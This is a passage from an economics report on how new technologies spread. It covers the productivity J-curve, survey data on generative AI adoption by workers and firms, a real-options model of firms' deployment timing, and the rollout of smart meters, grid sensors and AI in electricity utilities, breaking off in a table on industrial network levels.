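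A firm that adopts a new technology buys equipment, which the statistics count as investment. It also trains its staff, redesigns its procedures and adapts its software. These are investments too, because the firm spends on them now and benefits later, but the statistics mostly leave out the resulting assets. While the firm is building them, it uses workers and machines that could have been making goods, so it seems less productive. Later the assets help to produce goods, and because they weren't recorded as capital, the firm's productivity appears to have grown more than it has.

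Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each normally make one unit of goods a year. For two years it assigns ten of them to design a new process and train the others. In the third year those ten return to production, and the new process adds five units.

| Year | Goods made | Hidden asset built | Measured productivity | Productivity with hidden assets counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
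| 1 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 105 | 0 | 1.05 | 1.00 |

Measured productivity jumps by 17 per cent between the second and third years, but the five extra units are just a 25 per cent return on the 20 units that the firm gave up. The example leaves out any improvement in technology, which would raise both columns. On a graph, measured productivity dips below the true line and then rises above it, forming a J.

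For a whole economy, the error in the growth rate of total factor productivity is

true growth − measured growth = h × s × (growth of investment − growth of capital)

Here h is the value of the hidden assets that firms build for each dollar of recorded investment in the technology, and s is that investment as a share of output. If h is 2, s is 2 per cent, investment is growing by 20 per cent a year and the capital stock by 5 per cent, the official figures understate productivity growth by 2 × 0.02 × 15 = 0.6 percentage points a year. If investment then stops growing while the capital stock still grows by 5 per cent, the figures overstate productivity growth by 0.2 points. Once both grow at the same rate, the error in the growth rate disappears, even though firms may still be spending heavily on training and reorganisation.

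Estimating h is difficult because the hidden assets are, by definition, unrecorded. Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer it from the stock market. If investors value companies at more than their recorded assets, and the excess is larger in companies with more computers, they attribute the excess to hidden assets that go with computers and to the cost of installing them. An earlier study by Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Shinkyu Yang found that each dollar of computer capital was associated with as much as $11.80 of market value, with a standard error of about $4. Taken literally, this implies more than ten dollars of training, procedures and other unrecorded assets for each dollar of equipment. But the method depends on share prices being accurate, and a well-run company may have both a high share price and many computers without one causing the other.

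The published version of *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) estimates that American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent higher than the official measure, after adjusting for hidden assets related to computer hardware and software. In the paper's model, the gap should eventually close as those assets pay off. A gap of this size thirty years after Solow's remark would mean that firms were still building hidden assets faster than the returns were appearing. Such a long delay also makes the theory hard to refute with national statistics, because disappointing growth can always be explained by returns that are still to come.

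*The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective* (Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial test by applying the method to listed firms in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan from 2006 to 2020. It found that official figures understated American productivity growth by up to 1.4 percentage points a year after correcting for software alone, and by up to 1.6 after also correcting for research and organisational assets. The understatement was much smaller in Europe and Japan, although productivity growth had slowed there too.

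Bounfour and colleagues suggest that European and Japanese firms used software developed by American companies and avoided costly reorganisation. If so, hidden investment cannot explain most of their slowdown. The software estimates are also rough, because the researchers had no software figures for individual firms and assigned each firm its industry's average ratio. They also used a Japanese survey to estimate spending on software subscriptions in all five countries.

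### Who gained after 1995

The faster productivity growth of 1995–2004 looked like the payoff David had predicted. When Oliner and Sichel repeated their accounting in 2000, they attributed about two-thirds of a roughly one-percentage-point rise in productivity growth to the use of information technology and the production of computers combined.

Computers can raise national productivity through the industries that make them or the industries that use them. If a factory turns out twice as much computing power with the same staff, the national average rises even if customers get nothing useful from the machines. Robert Gordon, a prominent sceptic, argued in 2000 that, after adjusting for the business cycle, productivity had not accelerated outside the manufacture of durable goods, chiefly computers. Kevin Stiroh later found more evidence of gains from using computers. In his industry data,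 productivity also accelerated more in industries that had invested heavily in information technology than in the rest.

The later evidence for manufacturing is weaker. *Return of the Solow Paradox?* (Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues, 2014) compared American manufacturing industries that used a lot of information technology with those that used little, excluding computer makers. The heavy users had somewhat faster productivity growth on some measures, but not after the late 1990s. Where their output per worker did rise faster, it was because output fell but employment fell even more quickly. This is hard to reconcile with large efficiency gains from the technology, which one would expect to lead these industries to cut prices and sell more. The study does not cover retailing, wholesaling or finance, which provide much of the evidence for gains among industries that use information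 technology.

The slowdown after 2004 is also a problem for the optimists. If American business had kept up the productivity growth of 1995–2004, its output in 2015 would have been about $2.9 trillion higher, in 2009 prices. Electrification and computers each seem to have led to roughly a decade of rapid growth, but economists still disagree about how much of the growth in the computer era came from using computers.

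### A lag in use and a lag in productivity

Arguments about the Solow paradox often merge the adoption lag, or *lag in use*, with the *lag in productivity*, which is the time between a technology's use and a rise in output per unit of input. National statistics cannot separate the two, because productivity stays flat both when few firms have computers and when many have them but have not yet learned to use them well.

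The cross-country studies date personal computers from 1973. Counting from then, it took 11 years until a quarter of American workers used a computer at work and about 20 until nearly half did. Some of these workers used terminals connected to larger computers, an older technology. Counting from the first commercial computers of the early 1950s, it took about 40 years until nearly half of workers used one. National productivity growth picked up around 1995, 11 years after use reached a quarter and about two years after it approached one half. The firm-level studies, which count from when a company increases its stock of computers, suggest that much of the gain takes five to seven years to appear.

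Oliner and Sichel mainly explain the lag in use, since they argue that the stock of computers was too small to matter. David's argument concerns both the lag in use and the lag in productivity, while the J-curve mostly concerns the second. Which lag to add to a capability date depends on what the forecaster wants to know. A security team has an AI system in working use once it relies on the system to find flaws, even if the company's output per hour never rises. A forecast of that date based on the 1973–95 productivity record would include years when people already had computers on their desks.

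The two lags can overlap, though. A grid operator may have to retrain its control-room staff and rewrite its procedures before it can safely act on an AI system's advice. In that case, some of the hidden investment in the J-curve comes before the deployment date, and a forecaster who counts only the time needed to buy and install the software will predict too early a date.

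## Generative AI in ordinary firms since 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within four years, more than six in ten working-age Americans were using *generative AI*, software that produces text, images, computer code or other content on request. By this measure, generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. Adoption is much lower by other measures. Only about a quarter of American firms told the Census Bureau that they had recently used AI of any kind, and workers used generative AI for only about 6 per cent of their working hours.

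### People who use it

In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) reported the first nationally representative American survey of generative AI use. They added questions to an online survey of adults aged 18 to 64, modelled on the government's monthly labour force survey, and received about 5,000 responses in August 2024. They found that 39.4 per cent of adults used generative AI. Among employed people, 28 per cent used it for work, and 10.6 per cent did so every workday.

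Generative AI spread faster than the personal computer or the internet, measured from each technology's first mass-market product. It reached 39.5 per cent of adults two years after ChatGPT's launch. The internet had reached 20 per cent two years after it opened to commercial traffic in 1995, and personal computers 20 per cent three years after the IBM PC of 1981. The lead came from use at home, while at work generative AI spread at a similar rate to the personal computer.

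The cross-country studies measure adoption from earlier dates, 1973 for the personal computer and 1983 for the internet, which would make both look even slower. Early PC buyers also had to pay for a machine, while ChatGPT, like 4G, could use equipment already in place.

Adoption has kept rising. Bick, Blandin and Deming's quarterly series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, rose from 44.6 per cent of adults in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. The first draft of their paper put the 2024 figure at 39.4 per cent, so comparing the draft with the latest reading would overstate the growth. The companion series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, rose from 33.3 to 45.2 per cent of employed adults over the same period. Gallup got a similar result when it polled 23,717 employees in February 2026. Half used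 AI at work, but only 13 per cent used it daily, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026).

Employers seem to influence whether workers use generative AI, even though anyone can open it in a browser. In the 2024 survey, 27 per cent of workers had an employer that encouraged them to use it. Of these, 82.9 per cent used it, compared with 7.1 per cent of those without encouragement. These figures imply that about four in five people who used it at work had their employer's encouragement. Some employers may have encouraged staff who were already using it, so the gap does not measure the effect of encouragement.

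### Hours of use

Bick and colleagues measured how heavily workers used generative AI by asking on how many days they had used it in the previous week and for how long on those days. Workers chose from ranges, such as 15 minutes to an hour, so their answers give a lower and an upper bound on the time they used it. In August 2024 generative AI assisted with between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of all American work hours. A 2025 version of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-assisted time saved at work so far* (2025), raised the range to between 1 and 5 per cent.

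The share of work hours assisted by generative AI rose by about half between late 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, from 4.1 to 6.3 per cent, according to the latest figures in FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* Both figures are midpoints between a lower and an upper bound, as the notes to Bick, Blandin and Deming's series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* explain. The original range has a midpoint of 2 per cent, but it is not consistent with this series, so comparing it with the 6.3 per cent would wrongly suggest that the share had tripled.

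Most of that rise came from new users. The share of employed adults who had used generative AI for work in the past week grew from 28.2 to 39.2 per cent. If users work average hours, each weekly user used AI for about 15 per cent of their working time in late 2024 and 16 per cent in mid-2026, or a little over six hours in a 40-hour week.

The survey also asks users how many extra hours they would have needed to do the same work without AI. In Bick, Blandin and Deming's series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, the reported savings equal 1.4 per cent of all work hours in the last quarter of 2024 and 2.2 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. These estimates are rough, because few people can know how long a task would have taken without AI. An independent calculation gives a similar figure. In five randomised studies, generative AI raised productivity on the tasks tested by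 a median of 25 per cent. Applying that gain to 6.3 per cent of hours implies a gain of about 1.6 per cent for the whole workforce, if results from small experiments hold across the economy.

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". In four survey waves from August 2025 to May 2026, they showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which they did and which of those they used generative AI for. In four out of five occupations, more than 20 per cent of workers used it. But no task had a usage rate above 70 per cent among the people who did it, so people with very similar jobs differed widely in their use of AI.

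The same study tested how well technical feasibility predicts use. It compared actual use across tasks with other researchers' "exposure scores", which rate how likely generative AI is to affect each task. The scores explained between 7 and 44 per cent of the variation in use, depending on which score was used. Clerical and administrative workers used AI less than their scores predicted, perhaps because of modest technical skills or rules on compliance and data privacy. Workers with more autonomy often used it more than predicted. The date when AI becomes able to do a task is therefore a weak guide to where people will be using it a few years later, even in office work.

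### Firms that use it

The main official source on firms is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes to 200,000 businesses every two weeks, out of a total of 1.2 million (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". A firm that used a chatbot only to draft emails could reasonably answer no. The Bureau then began to ask about AI "in any business function", and the reported share of businesses using AI jumped. Poleg, in *Firms using AI*, warns against reading that jump as growth in adoption.

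When asked the old question, 5.4 per cent of firms said they used AI in February 2024, and about 9 per cent did by mid-2025. The second figure was in line with firms' plans at the start of 2025, when around 9 per cent expected to use AI within six months, according to a Federal Reserve note (2026). In November 2025, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* put the employment-weighted share in the same series at 11 per cent, down a percentage point from shortly before, with sharp falls among firms with more than 250 employees.

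On the new question, AI use stayed between 17 and 20 per cent from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows use rising from 17.3 per cent for 3–16 November 2025 to 24.6 per cent for 21 September–4 October 2026. The chart breaks its line where the Bureau reworded the question, so wording may account for part of the rise. In Willison's averages of the latest six surveys, 40.7 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.8 per cent of those with 20 to 49.

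Taken at face value, the rise from 17.3 to 24.6 per cent implies a slope of about 0.5 a year on a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 per cent, more than three times the slope for electric motors in American factories. The share of firms using AI would then reach half around the end of 2028 and nine-tenths in 2033. With a ceiling of 60 per cent, it would reach half about a year later and never reach nine-tenths. These estimates are rough, because eleven months of data are not enough to show which ceiling is right, and a forecast from the electrification figures for 1889–99 predicted much faster adoption than occurred.

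Other sources report that a much higher share of firms use AI. Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, counts businesses that spend money on AI. Its article *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* (2026) blames the low official figures on the Bureau's old survey question. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) also reports the share of businesses that pay for AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and a Japanese news report, @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), gives the results by country. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) covers a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 graduates of the bank's training programme for small businesses.

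| What counts as use | Period | US firms, % | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI used in the past two weeks to produce goods or services | June 2025 | about 9 | Federal Reserve |
| AI used in the past two weeks in any business function | Sept–Oct 2026 | 24.6 | Kent Applied |
| Business paid for an AI product or service | Sept 2026 | over 50 | FRED Blog |
| Executive reports that the firm uses some form of AI | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 78 | @IT |
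| Small-business owner from the Goldman Sachs programme reports using AI | Aug 2026 | 86 | The Tribune |

Part of the gap comes from counting firms equally, because most firms are tiny. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed a special Census supplement covering November 2025 to January 2026 and found that 18 per cent of firms used AI, but that those firms accounted for 32 per cent of employment. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the share using AI was 50 to 60 per cent. The samples also differ, since owners who sign up for a business course are probably keener than average to try new tools, and Ramp's customers may be too.

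Firms that have adopted AI often use it narrowly. In the Census supplement, 57 per cent of adopters used AI in three or fewer business functions. In the Goldman Sachs survey, only 18 per cent of the businesses that used AI had fully integrated it into their core operations.

### From use to results

In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, about nine in ten executives reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity over the previous three years, and about as many reported no effect on employment. Yet if AI saves American workers about 2 per cent of their hours, their employers should be producing slightly more, or the same with slightly less labour. AI raised sales per employee by an average of 0.29 per cent, according to @IT. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

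The gap between the workers' answers and the executives' could have several causes. Workers may overestimate the time they save, or spend it on something other than extra output. Executives would also struggle to detect a 1 or 2 per cent gain among the other changes that affect a firm's sales over three years. The survey cannot separate these explanations. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 per cent over the following three years, but those at 60 per cent of firms still expected no effect.

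The executives' average does not show the early dip in productivity that the J-curve theory predicts. This is weak evidence against the theory, because a manager may not notice the output lost while staff test an AI tool.

McKinsey's 2026 survey, summarised in *58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026*, a digest by the software vendor Fullstory, covers more ambitious uses. Among respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40 per cent were scaling up AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision), compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 per cent. Of all respondents, 37 per cent reported a positive effect on earnings before interest and taxes, about the same as the year before. Agents that a company began to roll out in 2026 would hardly have affected its profits yet,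 so one would expect a flat share whether or not they eventually pay off.

Work can also pile up at the next stage. In Fullstory's own survey of people who manage websites and apps, 80 per cent reported that AI had increased the time they spent reviewing work. Software is especially prone to this problem because customers gain nothing from new code until someone has checked, tested and released it. Coding is also the most common use of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, accounting for 36 per cent of sampled conversations in August 2025. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of conversations about creating new code rose from 4.1 to 8.6 per cent in eight months. These figures measure activity at the start of the process, which may grow much faster than the number of finished products.

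Appel and colleagues also studied businesses that connect Claude directly to their own software. They concluded that complex uses depend on giving the model the right information about the business, and that the cost of modernising data may be a bottleneck for some firms. The need for similar complementary investment slowed electrification, although organising records should take less time than replacing a factory.

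*The Deployment Wall* (Costa, 2026) makes a stronger claim, that organisational obstacles now matter more than the quality of the models. It cites research by MIT's Project NANDA, which found that about 95 per cent of corporate generative AI pilots had no measurable effect on profit and loss. The paper describes six hurdles, from choosing a model and integrating it with company systems to redesigning work and getting a financial return. If 60 per cent of the projects that reach each hurdle clear it, fewer than 5 per cent clear all six. Costa's rates are only illustrative, so the match with the 95 per cent figure does not confirm the theory. Costa works for HCLTech, a technology services company, and based the framework partly on experience of leading such deployments.

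### Why a firm may rationally wait

A manager who is sure that AI will be profitable may still be right to delay full deployment. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can fully deploy today's system, run a small pilot, or wait. It uses *real-options theory*, which treats the freedom to postpone an irreversible investment as an asset with its own value. Holding back lets the firm see how good the next model is before it spends money on integration and training that it cannot recover when a better model comes out.

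Let m be the quality of AI this year, M its uncertain quality next year, and μ the average of M. A firm with organisational skill k earns k × m a year from a deployed system, and full deployment costs I. With the scale of the business set to 1, the three choices are worth

deploy now = km − I + δ(k + d)(m + ρ(μ − m))

pilot = −p + δ × average of max(0, (k + l)M − I)

wait = δ × average of max(0, kM − I)

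Here δ discounts next year's earnings. The firm gains skill d by running the full system, or skill l from a pilot that costs p. The parameter ρ is the share of next year's improvement that a system installed today can absorb without further spending. The max(0, …) is there because the firm can decline next year's AI if it is still not worth the cost.

Tewari's illustrative values are I = 2, k = 0.8, m = 1, d = 0.2, l = 0.4, p = 0.12 and δ = 0.95, and we read the monetary ones as millions of dollars. Tewari uses a smooth probability distribution for M. For simpler arithmetic, suppose that M is equally likely to turn out to be 1.2 or 2.4, an average of 1.8, and that ρ is 20 per cent.

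If the firm deploys now, it pays 2 and earns 0.8, a loss of 1.2 in the first year. Next year its skill is 1.0 and its system has improved only from 1 to 1.16, so it earns 1.16, worth 0.95 × 1.16 = 1.10 today. Overall it loses about 0.10. If it waits, it would earn only 0.8 × 2.4 = 1.92 even in the better outcome, less than the cost of 2, so it never deploys and gains nothing. If it runs a pilot, its skill rises to 1.2. It then earns 2.88 for a cost of 2 in the good outcome, and doesn't deploy in the bad one. The pilot is worth 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.88 − 0.12, or about 0.30, and is the best choice.

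| AI quality next year | Improvement absorbed (ρ) | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 or 2.4 | 20% | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 1.2 or 2.4 | 80% | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 1.8 or 3.0 | 20% | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.19 |

In the last row, the firm expects faster progress. Deploying now has become slightly profitable, but the pilot's advantage has grown from 0.40 to 0.70 because a system installed today would miss most of the improvement. Faster progress can therefore make AI more valuable and still give firms a reason to postpone full deployment. The exception is the middle row, where the installed system can absorb 80 per cent of the improvement and the firm should deploy at once. Tewari's smooth distribution produces the same ranking in all three cases.

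The adoption model helps explain why individual use of generative AI is so far ahead of its integration into company processes. A chatbot subscription costs little to start, and the supplier upgrades the AI model, so a worker gains almost nothing by waiting. A company takes a much bigger risk if it rebuilds its billing process around one AI model.

The model cannot show how long firms will wait, because it has only two periods and its values are not estimates from real firms. Tewari, who works at a firm that invests in AI companies, also notes that competition reduces the value of waiting. Costa argues that waiting is the most expensive strategy if deployment is the real obstacle, because firms that start now build skills that latecomers cannot easily buy. The two positions differ less than they seem to, since a good pilot also builds such skills. Adoption surveys cannot show which position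 is right, because a firm that is sensibly waiting would give the same answers as one that cannot get its project to work.

### Office use and critical sectors

These figures include some critical sectors. In the Kent Applied chart, 27.6 per cent of health care and social assistance businesses used AI in September–October 2026, slightly more than the national average. But the Census question covers any business function, so some of these businesses may use AI only to draft letters.

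Most of the AI use in these surveys is optional, and mistakes do little harm. A worker can ignore a bad draft, and the business carries on if the chatbot is unavailable. An operator that lets AI control switching on a power network needs evidence beforehand that the system is reliable, and a way to keep going if it fails. Bick, Blandin and colleagues found the lowest use in personal service jobs and in tasks that involve manual work or direct contact with people or equipment. They suggest that responsibility or liability may limit use where the work involves care or safety. The speed at which office workers adopted ChatGPT is therefore a poor basis for predicting when control rooms will deploy AI.

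Tewari's model suggests that an infrastructure operator may have more reason to wait than an office does if it has to test and approve every new model before using it, because a system installed today would gain little from later improvements. But attackers may use the new models while a security team waits, and that risk could justify deploying a system that will soon be out of date.

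## Electricity grids and industrial control systems

A utility that adds new equipment to its network usually has to convince a regulator that customers should pay for it, and then keep the power on during installation. Over the past two decades, American electricity companies have done this with smart meters and high-speed grid sensors. Both technologies worked years before most of the network had them, and records show what took up much of that time.

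### From business case to working equipment

An investor-owned utility in the United States usually has a local monoply, and a state commission decides what it may charge. Before a large project, the utility therefore draws up a business case and asks the commission to approve the plan and how customers will pay for it. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's staff report *2025 Assessment of Demand Response and Advanced Metering* (2025) describes several such cases for smart meters.

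Kentucky Power's request for new meters has a 2024 case number, and the state commission approved it in July 2025. The company had to show that customers needed the meters and that replacing the old ones was not "wasteful duplication". The commission kept the right to examine the spending later. Rhode Island Energy's case has a 2022 number, and the written order came in May 2025, although the commissioners may have decided earlier. They approved the meters but rejected the company's proposed way to charge for them and capped the capital cost it could recover.

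The utility also has to choose a supplier and agree a contract. According to RMI's *The Diffusion Problem*, an essay by a veteran of Microsoft's AI for Earth programme, procurement cycles at utilities run five to seven years. The essay gives no source for this figure and does not say when a cycle begins or ends. The figure may include the regulator's approval, so adding it to the approval times above could count the same years twice.

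The next step is testing. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) enforces them. Any system with access to the computers that run this grid must meet strict requirements for access control, change management and vulnerability assessment (Mondaq, *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector*, 2026). The most detailed official advice on testing AI is in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight US and foreign partner agencies. The agencies recommend starting on purpose-built test equipment, moving to realistic systems with real controllers attached, and only then testing in live operation. They do not say how long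 each stage should take.

Engineers can often install equipment on a power line or a water pump only when it is out of service, so they have to wait for an outage that the operator has planned for a period of low demand. Meters are simpler to replace, but there are many of them. Kentucky Power plans to start replacing its meters in 2026 and finish by the end of 2029. National Grid received approval to replace its upstate New York meters in November 2020 and planned to take about six years. In June 2025, with the work still unfinished, it needed another decision from the regulator on how to estimate bills when a new meter failed to send a reading.

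Operators also have to learn the new system, and a cautious utility runs it alongside the old one before relying on it. CISA and its partners advise keeping a way to return to conventional automation or manual control if an AI system fails, so staff must also keep practising the old skills.

Some of these steps can overlap, since a company can train staff while it installs equipment. For the meters in Kentucky and New York, the planned time from approval to completion was about four and a half to six years, not counting the approval process.

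The age of the existing equipment affects when a utility starts. Kentucky Power's old meters could already send readings automatically, which made replacing them harder to justify. Many control systems contain older equipment that lacks standard data formats, and CISA warns that utilities may have to redesign parts of these systems before AI can use the data. Digital equipment can also need replacing sooner than people expect. Many rural electric cooperatives have replaced their first smart meters or plan to, according to *Electric Cooperatives Continue to Lead Industry AMI Deployment* (2026), from their trade association, NRECA. Large American rollouts began only in the mid- to late 2000s, so many of these meters will have lasted less than twenty years.

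### Smart meters

A smart meter records electricity use at least every hour and sends the data to the utility at least once a day. The table shows how quickly smart meters spread in the United States. The 2009 figure comes from Guidehouse Insights. The 2011 figure comes from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA, 2012), which counted customers instead of meters. The rest are from FERC.

| End of year | Smart meters, millions | Share of US total, % |
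|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 6.7 | 4.7 |
| 2009 | – | about 9 |
| 2011 | 33 | 23 |
| 2014 | 58.5 | 40.5 |
| 2017 | 78.9 | 51.9 |
| 2020 | 103.1 | 64.6 |
| 2023 | 128.4 | 76.8 |

The share took ten years to rise from about 5 per cent to just over half. NRECA's figures for 2024 are higher, at 87 per cent of meters for cooperatives and 83 per cent for the rest of the industry.

The fastest growth coincided with a large public subsidy. The American Recovery and Reinvestment Act of 2009 gave the Department of Energy $4.5 billion to modernise the grid. *Beyond Billing* (2026), in the Electric Power Research Institute's EPRI Journal, credits the act with accelerating a shift that a few large utilities had already begun. A logistic curve through the 2009 and 2014 shares has a slope of 0.39 a year. Between 2014 and 2023 the slope was 0.18, not much steeper than the 0.147 for electric motors in American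 factories.

A forecaster who extended the 2009–14 curve would have expected smart meters to reach 96 per cent by 2023. Extending the early electrification figures leads to the same mistake, but the subsidy probably explains part of the error for smart meters. The act may have brought forward projects that utilities would have carried out anyway and left the harder cases for later.

Smart meter growth after 2014 hardly resembles an S-curve. Utilities added between 6 and 9 million meters every year, with no surge or slowdown. One would expect this if the pace depended on how many projects regulators approved and how many meters crews could install, rather than on customers copying their neighbours. The utility usually decides for a whole district, although some states let customers refuse. A 2025 Colorado law requires utilities to notify residential customers 90, 60 and 30 days before installation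 and to explain that they can keep a different kind of meter.

Technology does not easily explain the differences between regions, because utilities everywhere could buy similar meters. In 2014 the share was 80 per cent in Texas and 10 per cent in New York and New England combined. By 2023 it had reached 25.4 per cent in New England and 90.1 per cent in the group of states that includes Texas. A single deployment date for the American grid would therefore have been badly wrong for Boston, Houston or both.

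Rural cooperatives adopted smart meters early, partly because driving to scattered houses to read meters is expensive. NRECA reports that 48 per cent of cooperatives' meters were smart in 2013. Among utilities with any residential smart meters, 76 per cent of cooperatives and 61.5 per cent of publicly owned utilities had converted every household, compared with 10 per cent of investor-owned utilities, according to the American Public Power Association's *How Many Utilities Have Installed AMI?*. Cooperatives are smaller, which makes full conversion easier, and their customers own them, so the people who pay for the meters receive the savings.

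Utilities can install smart meters without using all their functions. EPRI Journal calls the rollout an undeniable success by the numbers, but argues that utilities have yet to realize its full value beyond billing. New Mexico's regulator seems to have had a similar concern in 2025, when it proposed that utilities quantify the benefits of new smart meters and show how they would fully use them.

### Grid sensors after the 2003 blackout

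On 14 August 2003 a power failure in Ohio spread through the north-eastern United States and Ontario and left about 50 million people without electricity. The New York Times' *New Tools for Keeping the Lights On* (2013) reports that investigators later found two little-known instruments had recorded signs of trouble an hour in advance. Nobody in a control room saw the readings, because the instruments had no live data connection.

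These instruments were *phasor measurement units* (PMUs). A PMU measures voltage and current, typically 30 to 60 times a second, and timestamps each reading to within a microsecond using satellite signals. This lets operators compare the timing of the electrical wave at places hundreds of miles apart. A growing difference between two regions may mean that the lines connecting them are under strain. NASPI's *Synchrophasor Technology Fact Sheet* explains that conventional monitoring systems often report only every four to six seconds, too slowly to show some of the oscillations that precede a blackout. NASPI, the North American SynchroPhasor Initiative, is a volunteer group of engineers and companies that promotes the technology.

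Utilities fixed some problems quickly after the blackout. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a large federal power company, drew up 268 ideas for improving its control-room tools. It had carried out 190 of the easiest by 1 October, less than seven weeks after the blackout, according to Robertson and Boston. Many of these were changes to control-room screens, such as new colours and highlighting for information operators might otherwise overlook. They needed no new equipment on the network and no cooperation from other companies.

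PMUs took much longer. At the time of the blackout, they were still a research project at a few utilities in the eastern grid. Utilities and grid operators pushed for wider use in 2003 "to no avail", according to Inside Climate News' *Western States to Ease Electrical Grid Woes with an Old Technology*. In 2009, six years after the blackout, NASPI counted only 200 networked PMUs in North America, all research-grade.

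The Recovery Act then paid half the cost of a federal programme that planned about 850 networked PMUs at 57 utilities and grid operators (U.S. Department of Energy, 2016). There were about 500 networked units in March 2012, according to NASPI figures cited by EIA, and almost 1,700 by October 2014, when NASPI said that they provided "almost 100% visibility" of the high-voltage grid. *Synchrophasor Applications for Wide Area* reports fewer than 500 in 2009 and nearly 2,000 about six years later. The two sources may define a PMU differently, but in both the number more than tripled within about six years of the subsidy.

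Public and private spending totalled more than $357 million, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Advancement of Synchrophasor Technology* (2016). The federal grants and matching private money paid for sensors, fast data networks and work on common technical standards. The networks and standards probably mattered as much as the hardware. A PMU in Ohio is most useful when operators can compare its readings with those from Michigan and New York, so the first company to install one gained little until its neighbours did the same, which gave each company a reason to wait for the others.

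PMU coverage was nearly complete 11 years after the blackout, and roughly half of that time passed before the subsidy began. Full use came well after coverage, and for a decade PMUs mainly supplied data for people to look at. In late 2013 the Bonneville Power Administration, which runs much of the grid in the Pacific Northwest, had the only PMU network in the West designed to take automatic control actions, according to T&D World's *The Pulse of the Grid* (2013). A year later, NASPI reported that operators were adding PMU data to some of their existing control-room displays as its quality improved.

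### AI that gives advice

Most of the AI that utilities have announced also gives employees information and leaves the decisions to them. It forecasts demand, finds equipment faults or helps plan new lines. Utilities have used forms of machine learning for years, and ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a paper from the Texas grid operator, lists current and possible future applications in operations and planning. At a March 2026 talk, Texas RE (2026), the body that oversees grid reliability in the state, described AI as applied statistics that "supports human decisions".

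Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned utility, announced in September 2026 that it was working with Google on weather and demand forecasts. Its finance chief told Utility Dive that a one-degree error in the temperature forecast can throw off the demand forecast by about 100 megawatts, and that buying emergency power on a very hot or cold day can cost up to $100,000 an hour. She expected better forecasts to save millions of dollars a year. The utility was also buying several hundred licences for Google's AI agent platform. It planned to let agents carry out some multi-step processes on their own, but declined to say which.

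Other utilities use AI for inspections. Southern California Edison began work around 2023 on AWARE, which looks for small distortions in the electrical wave that may show a component is about to fail, according to T&D World (2025). The New York Power Authority has used AI to analyse drone data on vegetation. Consolidated Edison, which supplies New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI to find potential equipment faults early and to improve its inspections and maps, but gave no figures on how well this works.

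A newer use is in connection studies, which check that the network can carry the extra load before a data centre or factory joins the grid. National Grid has deployed a system called GridCARE to find spare capacity for such customers. Exelon, one of the largest American utility groups, plans to deploy AI planning software from Continuum Industries across its companies. Exelon's investment fund first made contact with Continuum in December 2025, and the two companies announced the deployment the following September. Nine months is far less than RMI's five to seven years, but the software works on maps and plans in an office, where an engineer can correct its mistakes before anything is built.

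### AI that operates equipment

Electricity grids and industrial plants have used automatic control for decades. Protective devices disconnect a faulty line faster than any person could react, and industrial controllers follow fixed rules. Engineers can list the conditions that trigger these rules and test each one, which is harder to do for a model that has learned from data, especially if its accuracy changes as the plant changes.

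CISA and its partners use the Purdue model, a standard model of industrial networks, to show where AI fits. The lowest levels interact directly with the physical process, and the highest contain ordinary business computers.

| Level | What it contains | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and devices that move things | Supplies data for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models in some modern controllers, for example to detect anomalies or balance loads |
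| 2 | Supervision of one process | Early signs of equipment faults, with alerts to operators |
| 3 | Supervision of a whole site | Maintenance predictions and recommendations to operators |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Language models and agents for office work, and analysis of exported plant data |

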